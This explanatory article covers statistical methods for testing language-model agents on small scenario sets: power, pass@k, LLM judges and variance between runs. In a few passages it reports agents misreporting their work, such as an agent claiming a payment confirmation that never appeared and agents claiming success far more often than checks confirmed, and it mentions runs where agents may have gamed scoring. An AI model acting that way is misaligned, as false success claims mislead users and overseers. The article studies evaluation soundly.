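# Testing language-model agents on a few scenarios: success metrics, statistical tests and power

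## What an agent test on a few scenarios produces

A language-model agent is a language model together with the prompt, tools and control code that let it act over several steps. For example, it might read a bug report, search the code, edit a file, run the tests and try again if they fail. Developers and buyers compare agents by giving them the same tasks and counting how many each completes. The sets are often small, sometimes fewer than ten tasks, and an agent that completes a task on one run may fail it on the next with nothing changed. A gap between two scores can therefore come from a real difference between the agents or from luck. Statistical tests calculate how likely luck alone would be to produce a gap at least that large.

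A scenario is one test task with a fixed starting state and a rule for judging the outcome, and a run is one attempt by one agent at one scenario. The judgment often has to depend on more than what the agent writes. In an example from Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent says at the end of a run that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

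The terms for scenarios and runs vary between authors. Anthropic uses "task" and "trial". *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses "instance" and "sample", and reserves "scenario" for a set of tools and a starting environment that hosts many instances. Checking what each term means is useful because 50 scenarios and 50 runs are very different amounts of evidence.

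An agent test measures the model together with its prompt, tools and computing limit, never the model alone. For the purposes of the test, changing the prompt or the tools creates a new agent. The computing limit can also affect the result. In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results suggesting that modest limits make models look weaker at cybersecurity tasks than they are.

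### Why the sets stay small

Public benchmarks vary widely in size. Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work at a command line, has 89 tasks with five attempts at each, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). The cost survey *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) covers two much smaller benchmarks, RE-Bench with seven research-engineering environments and ResearchGym with five main tasks.

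Somebody has to build every scenario, and the work grows as agents improve. METR, which specialises in such tests, reports in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents had nearly exhausted its enlarged task suite, so it had to design longer tasks. METR also pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, to learn how long a human needs. Even for much simpler tasks, Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a run, and that the builder should have a working solution to prove the task is solvable.

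The next step is grading, which is fast and cheap when a program can check the result. When grading takes judgement, human experts are slow and expensive, and a model used as the judge has to be checked against them. In PaperBench, agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers and are scored on 8,316 separate criteria. Even pass-or-fail tasks need people. A full evaluation in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is about 1,000 runs. It should in theory finish in a day but typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the infrastructure breaks and partly because several reviewers read the runs in which the agent may have gamed the scoring.

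A single run can be long and expensive. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* benchmark, agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code, and one run of one of its largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600. The public leaderboard uses 15 programs, each in two programming languages, with three runs per task and a cap of seven days and 10 billion tokens per run. Software repair is cheaper, but *EarlyEval* (2026) still puts the cost of running one agent once through SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug reports, at several hundred dollars.

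But long, expensive runs do not explain every small set of scenarios. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison across nine benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 a run. Testing two agents on eight scenarios, with five runs per agent on each scenario, would cost about $150 at that price and $208,000 at the price of the long MirrorCode run. When a run costs about two dollars, the work of building and grading scenarios is a more likely reason for stopping at eight.

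Evaluators tend to repeat runs less when runs are expensive. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) reports three runs on each of 30 security exercises for the agents its authors built, but only one for the commercial agent used as a comparison, because of the tokens it consumed. Other evaluators run only part of a larger task set. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed finished benchmarks to find what share of the tasks would have supported the final verdict on which of two agents scored higher. The share was 15% on AppWorld, a set of app-use tasks, and 90% on SWE-bench Verified.

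Some teams also have good reasons to choose a small set. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, arguing that early changes to an agent have large effects, which show up in small samples. This is sound for early changes, but Anthropic adds that mature agents may need larger and harder sets. A team can also use its own tasks to test things that a public set can't. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general capability index, met the standard it sets for an employee.

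### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. Agents A and B each make five runs on each of the same eight scenarios. A run scores 1 if it solves the scenario and 0 if it does not. A grader could also award part marks, but this example doesn't use them.

| Scenario | A, runs 1 to 5 | A solved | B, runs 1 to 5 | B solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 5 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 5 | 1 1 1 0 1 | 4 |
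| 3 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 5 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 1 1 | 4 | 1 0 0 0 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 1 1 1 1 | 4 | 1 0 1 1 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 0 1 0 1 | 3 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 1 0 0 1 | 2 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 28 of 40 (70%) | | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Real studies have the same structure. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), for instance, uses ten runs of each model on each of 19 tasks. The mixture of scenarios with certain and uncertain outcomes is also realistic. METR found that an agent built on GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

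Agent A leads by 20 percentage points. It did better on five scenarios, tied on three, and did worse on none. Both agents failed scenario 8 in all ten runs, so the scenario may be hard or broken. According to Anthropic, a zero success rate over many attempts is most often a sign of a faulty task, but ten attempts are not many.

If the evaluator had stopped after one run of each agent on each scenario, A and B would have tied at five successes each. In the second runs, A succeeds on six scenarios and B on three. The order of successes within each row is invented, like the rest of the example, but if each agent's true chance of success on each scenario equals the rate in the table, A would tie with B or do worse in about 19% of single passes. Results also vary between repeats of real tests. *AgBench* (2026) reports three passes through the same 60 tasks in which the number of successes shifted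 by up to six. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists several causes of such shifts, including random sampling of the model's output, the hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure.

### Testing a difference

In scenario 4, A succeeded four times out of five and B twice. The null hypothesis is that the two agents are equally good. If so, the results are like ten cards, six marked "solved" and four marked "failed", that are shuffled and dealt five to each agent. There are 252 possible hands for A, and in 132 of them one agent ends up at least two successes ahead of the other.

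The p-value is that share, the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from "no difference" as the one that occurred. Here it is 132/252, or 0.52. Shuffling alone produces a gap at least as large as A's more than half the time, so scenario 4 by itself is almost no evidence that A is better. The calculation assumes the agents are equal, so 0.52 is not the probability that they are equal.

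Before looking at the data, the evaluator picks a significance level, usually 0.05 by convention, and calls a result statistically significant if the p-value is at or below it. With five runs each on one scenario, only scores of 5 to 0, 5 to 1 and 4 to 0 are significant at that level. No row of the table has a gap wider than two, so any case for A has to come from the eight scenarios together. The evaluator must then decide which cards may be shuffled together. Shuffling all 80 treats a run on scenario 1, where every run passed, as interchangeable with a run on scenario 8, where every run failed. That is hard to believe because the scenarios differ in difficulty, which is also why runs on the same scenario do not count as independent.

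A false positive, or type I error, is a finding of a difference where none exists. The significance level caps how often this happens when the null hypothesis is true; at 0.05, the cap is one time in twenty. A false negative, or type II error, is a failure to detect a difference that does exist. Huang's replays have a similar pair of errors, "false accept" and "false reject". He treats the result of the finished benchmark as the truth, so he can check each verdict against it, which is not possible in an ordinary test.

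Power is the probability of getting a significant result when a difference of a stated size exists. Suppose the true success rates on scenario 4 are the observed 80% for A and 40% for B, a difference that would matter a lot to a buyer. A test with five runs per agent would detect it about 14% of the time. The other 86% of such tests would produce no significant result, and a careless reader might conclude that the agents were about the same.

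P-values say nothing direct about how well an agent does. For that there is the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically move if someone repeated the whole study. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues that evaluations are experiments and should report it next to every score. For a success rate $p$ from $n$ independent pass-or-fail results he gives

$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

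For agent A, with $p = 0.7$ and $n = 40$, the standard error is 0.072, or about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that, over many repeated studies, about 95% of such ranges contain the true value. The usual method takes 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which gives A a range of 56% to 84%. As an estimate of A's success rate on scenarios in general, even this range is too narrow, because the formula treats all 40 runs as independent. In Miller's invented example, a model that gets 65.5% on 5,000 mathematics questions has a standard error of 0.7 points, about a tenth of A's.

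### Which question the test has to answer

"Is A better than B?" is still too vague to test.

An evaluator who calls one agent better may mean better on these exact scenarios. That is all that matters if the eight scenarios are the eight jobs the agent will do every week. Huang takes a finished set of results as fixed, and in that sense the agent with 28 successes is better than the one with 20. But the buyer also wants next week's runs to go well. That depends on each agent's underlying chance of success on each scenario, and five runs give only a rough estimate of that chance. Milletarì and Kundu note that enough independent attempts can make the uncertainty about a fixed benchmark's own average as small as anyone likes.

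More often, the evaluator means better on scenarios of this kind, here bug reports in general, and treats these eight as a sample. A thousand runs per scenario would measure the eight success rates almost perfectly but leave the success rate on a ninth as uncertain as before. Eight scenarios that an engineer picked because they seemed interesting are also not a random sample. Milletarì and Kundu treat tasks as independent draws from a wider population, and they warn that deliberately chosen or related tasks may need a different model and that no number of attempts corrects an unrepresentative mix.

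The two readings can give different verdicts on the same data. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions. In NIST's analysis of a science benchmark, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If a report states only that "A was significantly better", readers can't tell which kind of accuracy was tested.

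The evaluator may instead want to show that any difference is too small to matter. For example, if B costs a fifth as much to run as A, the team might switch as long as B is about equally good. A non-significant result isn't enough to show this, because a test with 14% power, as on scenario 4, would usually miss a real difference of the assumed size. The team has to state before the test how large a loss in performance it would accept, then show that the true loss is smaller. Each of these questions needs its own analysis, and an evaluator who chooses the question only after seeing results of 70% and 50% can usually find one that gives the preferred answer.

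## What correctness and solution rate measure

In the invented data set, a run either solves its scenario or fails. Many graders also record partial success. For example, a scenario might require an agent to book a meeting, invite five people and send each of them the right notes, and a run might complete only some of these steps. Evaluators commonly score such a run in one of two ways.

Suppose a run meets $m$ of a scenario's $r$ requirements. Its correctness score is $m/r$, and it counts as solved only if $m = r$. An agent's solution rate is the share of its runs that were solved, and its mean correctness is the average of its runs' correctness scores. Mean correctness is never lower than the solution rate, because every solved run scores 1 and the others score at least 0.

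Mean correctness and solution rate can rank agents in opposite orders. An agent that meets nine of ten requirements in every run has a mean correctness of 90% and a solution rate of 0%. An agent that meets all ten in half its runs and five in the other half has a lower mean correctness, 75%, but a higher solution rate, 50%.

The choice between partial credit and an all-or-nothing score depends on how useful an incomplete result is. If a person will finish the work anyway, as with a draft report, a mostly complete result is still useful. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) uses an all-or-nothing score for multi-step requests because a single omitted or repeated step fails the user, however well the other steps went.

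The solution rate also depends on how many requirements the builder divides a task into. An agent that meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, has a mean correctness of 90% regardless of the number of requirements, but it will solve 59% of scenarios with five requirements and 35% of scenarios with ten.

Authors use both terms loosely, so readers have to check how each score is calculated. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), "functional correctness" means that a program passes all its unit tests, so the reported score is a solution rate. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) reports an "overall correctness" that is also all-or-nothing, because it requires both the right answer and the right sequence of tool calls. *Claw-Eval* (2026) counts a run as a pass if it scores at least 0.75. Under that rule, agent P passes every run and agent Q passes only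 half, so P ranks first again. The agents tested in *Claw-Eval* kept nearly the same order when the threshold moved to 0.70 or 0.80, but the order changed more at 0.90.

The choice of measure also determines which statistics apply. Solution rates are calculated from counts, while correctness scores are averaged. Many correctness scores are exactly 0 or 1, which can make tests of means less reliable.

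### Several attempts at the same scenario

Two further metrics describe what happens when an agent tries the same scenario more than once. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for agents that deal with customers, is the chance that all $k$ succeed. With $N$ scenarios, $n$ runs of each and $c_i$ successes on scenario $i$, the estimates are

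$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ runs out of $n$. Agent A solved scenario 6 in three of its five runs. Five runs make ten possible pairs. In three of the pairs both runs succeeded, in one pair both failed, and the other six had one of each. The scenario therefore contributes 30% to pass^2 and 90% to pass@2. Averaging over all eight scenarios gives these results:

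| Metric | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 (the solution rate) | 70% | 50% |
| pass@2 | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| pass^2 | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| pass@5 | 87.5% | 75% |
| pass^5 | 37.5% | 25% |

Two runs per scenario are enough to compute an estimate of pass@2, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* warns that estimating pass@$k$ from only $k$ attempts gives a noisy result. The paper's own estimates use all 200 programs generated for each problem, for values of $k$ up to 100. The invented example has only five runs per scenario, so one unlucky failure moves a scenario's pass^5 from 100% to 0%.

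Pass@k suits work where something can reliably pick out the successful attempt, as unit tests can for code. Without such a check, the user can't tell which of the k answers is right. When every attempt needs to succeed, pass^k is the better fit. *τ-bench* gives customer service as its example, and *AssetOpsBench* (2025) argues for pass^k in industrial maintenance, where retrying is impractical. However, *AssetOpsBench* reports pass^1 by default, which is the same as the solution rate and doesn't measure consistency.

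A's pass^2 is 57.5%, higher than the 49% obtained by squaring its solution rate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that raising the solution rate to the power k gives the exact pass^k when all attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, and otherwise gives a value no higher than pass^k. A's successes are concentrated on the easier scenarios, where a second success is likely to follow the first. Its failures are concentrated too, so its pass@2 is 82.5%, lower than the 91% that independent attempts with equal chances of success would give.

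The error can be much larger in real tests. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One agent had a pass@1 of 34.4%. From that figure alone, the shortcut predicts a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%, but the actual values were 52.9% and 15.5%.

### Twelve scenarios scored both ways

A joint study by the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes reports fully correct runs separately from the share of criteria met. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve office and customer-service scenarios, six designed by each institute. Each institute built its own version of all twelve and ran three unnamed models ten times on each, for 720 runs in total. A fourth model judged the runs against yes-or-no criteria written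 for each scenario, some about doing the task correctly and some about handling sensitive data safely.

On the six Singaporean scenarios, the correctness results were as follows, with 60 runs behind each pair of figures:

| Model | Fully correct runs, Singapore | Criteria met, Singapore | Fully correct runs, Korea | Criteria met, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 80.0% | 41.7% | 82.5% |
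| B | 58.3% | 91.3% | 35.0% | 85.6% |
| C | 50.0% | 80.0% | 43.3% | 82.2% |

In Singapore's runs, models A and C each met 256 of 320 criteria, but C had seven more fully correct runs. In Korea's runs, model B met the most criteria but had the fewest fully correct runs, much like agent P. It had only five fewer than C out of 60, a gap that chance could easily produce, so this is weak evidence that B is worse at finishing tasks. Model B's fall from 58.3% to 35.0% between two versions of the same scenarios is more striking. The institutes had agreed on the scenarios, the models and the judge, but not on the surrounding software.

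"Criteria met" also differs slightly from mean correctness as defined above. The institutes pooled all the criteria, so scenarios with more criteria count for more.

The scores also depend on which criteria and runs the evaluator counts. In one scenario, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands confidential details about the supplier. In Singapore's runs, models A and C met every correctness criterion, but none of their runs was fully safe. If solving the scenario includes keeping those details confidential, their solution rate there drops from 100% to 0%. Baek and colleagues also excluded runs that hit the step limit. This removed 17 of Singapore's 180 runs on the Korean scenarios, eight of them by model C. Counting those eight as failures would lower C's share of fully correct runs from 65% to 57%.

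People then checked the judge on a tenth of the runs. They agreed with it on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. Most disagreements were about interpretation. For example, one agent had to summarise a list of software issues without revealing secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The judge passed it for safety because no secrets leaked. The human reviewer said the criterion did not apply because the agent had never seen the secrets.

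Agreement on 99.3% of criteria is less reassuring for a solution rate, because one wrong verdict on a criterion can change the verdict on the whole run. In Singapore's sample, the judge and human disagreed on three of 408 criteria, each in a different run, so they agreed on every criterion in only 33 of 36 runs (91.7%). In Korea's sample, the disagreements were spread unevenly across models, with two for model A, five for model C and eleven for model B.

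### How grading errors enter the score

The agent itself is the least reliable grader of its work. Baek and colleagues describe an agent that clicked a payment button, reported a confirmation that never appeared in the browser's output, and then added the unconfirmed flights to a calendar. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) measured how much such claims distort a score. Agents had to install a code-analysis tool and run it on a real project, across 35 pairings of tool and project, and a person then reran each setup and inspected the output. Mini-SWE-Agent, running the model DeepSeek-V3.2, claimed success on every task, but the manual check confirmed 57% of them.

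Agents' claims of success can rank them in the wrong order because some agents exaggerate more than others. With the small model GPT-5-nano, Mini-SWE-Agent claimed 100% success and ExecutionAgent claimed 30%. The manual check found 9% and 40%. ExecutionAgent's claims were therefore too low, although the comparison is rough because Bouzenia and colleagues averaged the claims over three runs and checked only one run by hand. Agents can certainly miss their own successes. In one run, Mini-SWE-Agent produced a valid analysis but concluded from a stale status message that the environment had failed.

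When no program can check the outcome, evaluators often use a language model as the judge. *AgentCheck* (2026) compares its judge with two people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether an agent had noticed a failure, the judge agreed with each person (0.78 and 0.72) about as closely as the two people agreed with each other (0.75). *AgentCheck* still uses fixed checks to decide whether an agent passes or fails, and uses the judge only for diagnosis.

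Random mistakes by a judge are less dangerous than bias toward one agent. Suppose the true solution rates are 70% for agent A and 50% for agent B, and the judge misgrades 10% of each agent's successes and 10% of its failures. The measured rates are then 66% for A and 50% for B, so the gap shrinks but A stays ahead. If B writes long, confident reports and the judge therefore passes half of B's failed runs instead of 10%, B's measured rate rises to 70%, above A's 66%.

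Model judges tend to favour long and confident answers, as well as their own. *AssetOpsBench* runs the judge five times on each run and averages the results, which reduces random variation but not these biases. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a bias which differs between models can reverse their ranking. It adds that even if the judge stays the same, its error can change with each new version of an agent, because it has different outputs to assess. A judge validated on one version may therefore be inaccurate on the next.

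### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers usually defend an LLM judge by reporting that it agrees well with people, and then run ordinary statistical tests on its scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested this practice with evalstats, a software package for analysing small evaluations. Arawjo also tested the package in separate simulations of confidence intervals.

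Arawjo simulated studies in which the groups being compared were truly equal, so every significant result was a false positive. He added errors modelled on known faults of judges, such as favouring one group, rewarding length or avoiding the ends of the scale. He varied the size of the errors, the amount of random noise and the number of items, and repeated each setting 200 times. For each level of agreement between the judge and the simulated human scores, he recorded how often standard tests on the raw judge scores were significant at the 0.05 level.

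For ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". The rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced the false-positive rate, but it was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

In the simulations, a noisy judge agrees poorly with people, and its noise also makes a small bias hard for the test to detect. A precise judge with the same bias agrees well with people, but the test detects the bias as a difference between the groups. A bias that is identical for both groups cancels out, so the 37% figure doesn't apply to every evaluation with that kappa. Across the main set of simulated comparisons on numerical scores, which included unbiased judges, the false-positive rate averaged about 15%, three times the intended rate. An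 evaluator can't tell from kappa whether the judge's bias differs between the groups.

Arawjo also shows the problem in real data, with essays instead of agent runs. Six models graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their average score agreed with trained raters' scores at a kappa of 0.66 on a sample. Testing for a difference between topics gave a p-value of 0.0002 with the models' scores, but 0.47 with the raters' scores for all 860 essays. Much of the apparent difference came from the models scoring one topic about 0.15 points too high.

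### Correcting the judge with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference is a way to use a biased judge without inheriting its bias. It treats the judge's verdicts as cheap predictions and uses a small set of human verdicts to measure how wrong they are. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the version for a solution rate:

$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j).$$

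Here $\hat p$ is the share of runs that the judge passes. On each of the $m$ runs with a human verdict, $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's verdict and $Y_j$ is the person's, both coded as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Suppose an evaluator has 450 runs of one agent, each on a different scenario.

1. The evaluator picks 50 runs at random, and people grade them without seeing the judge's verdicts.
2. The judge grades all 450 runs. It passes 70% of the 400 that people did not grade.
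3. On the 50 shared runs, the judge passes six that people failed and fails one that people passed. Its average error is $(6-1)/50$, or 10 percentage points too generous.
4. The evaluator subtracts this from 70%, which gives a corrected solution rate of 60%.
5. The standard error has to include the uncertainty in both numbers. The variance is $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n$ for the judge's average over $n = 400$ runs, plus the variance of the judge's error divided by $m = 50$. Here that gives a standard error of 5.6 points.

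Using only the 50 human verdicts would have given a standard error of 6.9 points. Treating the judge's verdicts as the truth would have reduced it to 2.3 points, but the estimate itself would have been wrong. The judge's 400 extra verdicts therefore helped only as much as about 27 more human verdicts would have.

To compare two agents, the evaluator needs human verdicts for both, since the judge's errors may differ between them. If both agents ran the same scenarios, people should grade both agents' runs on each scenario in the sample. In Arawjo's simulations, corrected versions of nine standard tests kept the false-positive rate close to 5%, however well the judge agreed with people.

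The gain depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. The correction can multiply the effective size of the human sample by at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$, however many runs the judge grades. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* also credits this limit to Dorner and colleagues. Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4, where the limit is a factor of 1.67, and advises against using a judge at all when $\rho^2$ is below 0.2.

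The method also fails if the evaluator chooses the wrong runs for people to grade. If they grade only suspicious-looking runs, they will measure the judge's error on those runs alone. Adjusting the judge's instructions after looking at the sample is also a problem, because the judge will then look more accurate on those runs than on the rest. The correction assumes the human verdicts are correct, so it can't settle whether an agent that never opened the files handled them safely.

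Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-graded items per agent, and evalstats doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15. The two institutes' human check covered 12 runs per model in each country, which was enough to find odd verdicts but would be too few for evalstats. Eight scenarios are also too few, and evalstats can't yet combine the correction with repeated runs. The invented example has only 80 runs, so an evaluator who doubts the judge would do better to have people grade all of them.

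## Variation between runs and between scenarios

Even if people graded all 80 runs in the invented data set without mistakes, Agent A's 70% would still contain error from the agent's inconsistency and from the choice of scenarios. Extra runs of the same scenarios reduce only the error from inconsistency, so the evaluator needs more scenarios to reduce the rest.

### Splitting the variance

Write the score of run $j$ on scenario $i$ as

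$$Y_{ij} = \mu + b_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the agent's average over all scenarios of the kind the evaluator cares about, $b_i$ is how far the agent's average on scenario $i$ lies above or below $\mu$, and $e_{ij}$ is the random deviation of run $j$ from the agent's average on scenario $i$. The variance of $b_i$ across scenarios is $\sigma_b^2$, and the average variance of $e_{ij}$ within a scenario is $\sigma_w^2$. For pass-or-fail results, $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the agent's true chance of success on scenario $i$, so a scenario that the agent always or never solves contributes zero to $\sigma_w^2$.

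With $n$ scenarios and $T$ runs of each, the mean score equals $\mu$, plus the average of $n$ values of $b_i$, plus the average of $nT$ values of $e_{ij}$. An average of $n$ independent values has $1/n$ of the variance of a single value, and the variances of independent terms add up. So

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}.$$

Only the second term contains $T$, so an evaluator can make that term as small as they like by adding runs, but this doesn't change the first term. Adding scenarios shrinks both terms.

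The calculation for agent A goes as follows:

1. A's solution rates on the eight scenarios are 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Their sample variance is 0.126.
2. Within a scenario, the sample variance of five pass-or-fail results is $\tfrac{5}{4}\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$, which is 0.3 for scenario 6. The average over all eight scenarios is 0.125, the estimate of $\sigma_w^2$.
3. The 0.126 from step 1 is too high as an estimate of $\sigma_b^2$, because each rate comes from only five runs and still contains some luck. Subtracting $0.125/5 = 0.025$ leaves 0.101.
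4. The variance of A's mean score is $0.101/8 + 0.125/40 = 0.0157$, so the standard error is 12.5 percentage points.

There is a shortcut. Dividing the standard deviation of the eight solution rates by $\sqrt{8}$ gives the same 12.5 points, with no need to separate the two variances. Separating them is useful for planning, because it predicts what other designs would have achieved with the same agent:

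| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 16.8 points |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 12.5 points |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 11.4 points |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 7.5 points |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 4.0 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.4 points |

Going from five to fifty runs of each of the eight scenarios takes 360 more runs and lowers the standard error by about one point. Even unlimited runs of the same scenarios would not reduce it below 11.2 points.

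Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give a similar example with 400 runs in total. Running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each. They assume that $\sigma_b^2$ is about five times $\sigma_w^2$, a higher ratio than in any of their own measurements, but the reduction is still 65% if the two variances are equal.

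This argument leaves out the cost of building scenarios. If a new scenario costs as much as $c$ runs, the variance for a given budget is lowest with $\sqrt{c\,\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2}$ runs per scenario. For agent A, that is five runs when $c$ is about 20. Repeating runs is therefore reasonable when scenarios are expensive, but it can't replace having enough scenarios.

### What 40 runs are worth

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between scenarios:

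$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}.$$

$\rho$ is also the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. If $\rho$ is 0, the result of one run does not help to predict the next, and the runs can be treated as independent. If $\rho$ is 1, every later run of a scenario repeats the result of the first and adds no information. For agent A, $\rho = 0.101/0.226$, or about 0.45.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the total variance, so that $\sigma_b^2 = \rho\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_w^2 = (1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Putting these into the formula for the variance of the mean gives

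$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{nT}\,[1 + (T-1)\rho].$$

The fraction in front is the variance that $nT$ independent runs would have. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which repeating scenarios increases that variance. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would be equally precise. Agent A's design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.45 = 2.8$, so its 40 runs are as precise as about 14 independent runs. Agent B has an intraclass correlation of 0.54, so its 40 runs are as precise as about 13 independent runs.

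As $T$ grows, the effective sample size approaches $n/\rho$ but never exceeds it. Agent A's eight scenarios can provide no more information than about 18 independent runs, however often the evaluator repeats them.

Eight scenarios also give only a rough estimate of $\rho$. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.8, though it is approximate here because it assumes normally distributed scores. A's 40 runs could therefore carry as much information as 25 independent runs or as little as ten.

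These figures describe one agent's solution rate. The difference between A's and B's rates has a smaller standard error than we would get by combining their separate standard errors as if they were independent, because both agents faced the same scenarios and some of the variation from the choice of scenarios cancels out.

### Why the pooled formula goes wrong

Agent A's earlier standard error of 7.2 points came from a pooled analysis, which treats all runs as independent, even those from the same scenario. The standard error calculated from the scenario means is 12.5 points. For agent B, the pooled standard error is 7.9 points and the one from scenario means is 14.6.

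Miller explains the error by supposing that the questions in a test are drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and that the evaluator wants to know the model's average over that population. Each question is then one independent draw, so a formula that counts five answers to the same question as five draws will overstate the precision. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question first and calculating the standard error from those averages.

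The pooled standard error of 7.2 points is too small for scenarios in general, but it is too large for an evaluator who cares only about these eight. For that evaluator, the choice of scenarios adds no error, so the first term of the variance drops out and A's standard error is $\sqrt{0.125/40}$, or 5.6 points.

Even people who know about this kind of mistake can easily make it. Mustahsan and colleagues give the pooled formula, with $nT$ in the denominator, for building confidence intervals, but later in the paper they give the correct decomposition and warn against pooling. Their reported intervals mostly match a calculation from question averages. They ran GPT-5 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need reasoning and tools, and report a score of 44.2% with an interval from 28.1% to 60.4%. Applying the pooled formula to those 1,664 runs would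 give an interval from about 42% to 47%.

Miller also calculates how much repetition reduces the variance of the mean. In his example, the chances of success on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\sigma_b^2$ is 1/12 and $\sigma_w^2$ is 1/6. Compared with answering each question once, answering it twice reduces the variance by a third, four times by half and six times by five ninths. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many times each question is answered. He advises repeating until $\sigma_w^2/T$ is small compared with $\sigma_b^2$. For agent A, five runs already reduce $\sigma_w^2/T$ to a quarter of $\sigma_b^2$.

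When questions come in related groups, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group to the ordinary formula. An evaluator can use the same method for repeated runs by treating each scenario as a group. For agent A, this gives a standard error of 11.7 points instead of 12.5, because the clustered formula divides by $n$ where the usual sample variance divides by $n-1$. The difference would be negligible with hundreds of scenarios, but with eight it makes the standard error about 6% too small.

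### How much real agents vary from run to run

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the variation between runs by going through SWE-bench Verified ten times with each of 12 configurations, for a total of 60,000 runs. The configurations combined three models, two sets of control code and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token (a word or part of a word).

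Across ten passes, the standard deviation of a configuration's score was between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. The gap between the best and worst passes ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. All of this variation comes from the runs, since the tasks were the same in every pass. The paper also uses the spread to calculate how many passes a comparison needs.

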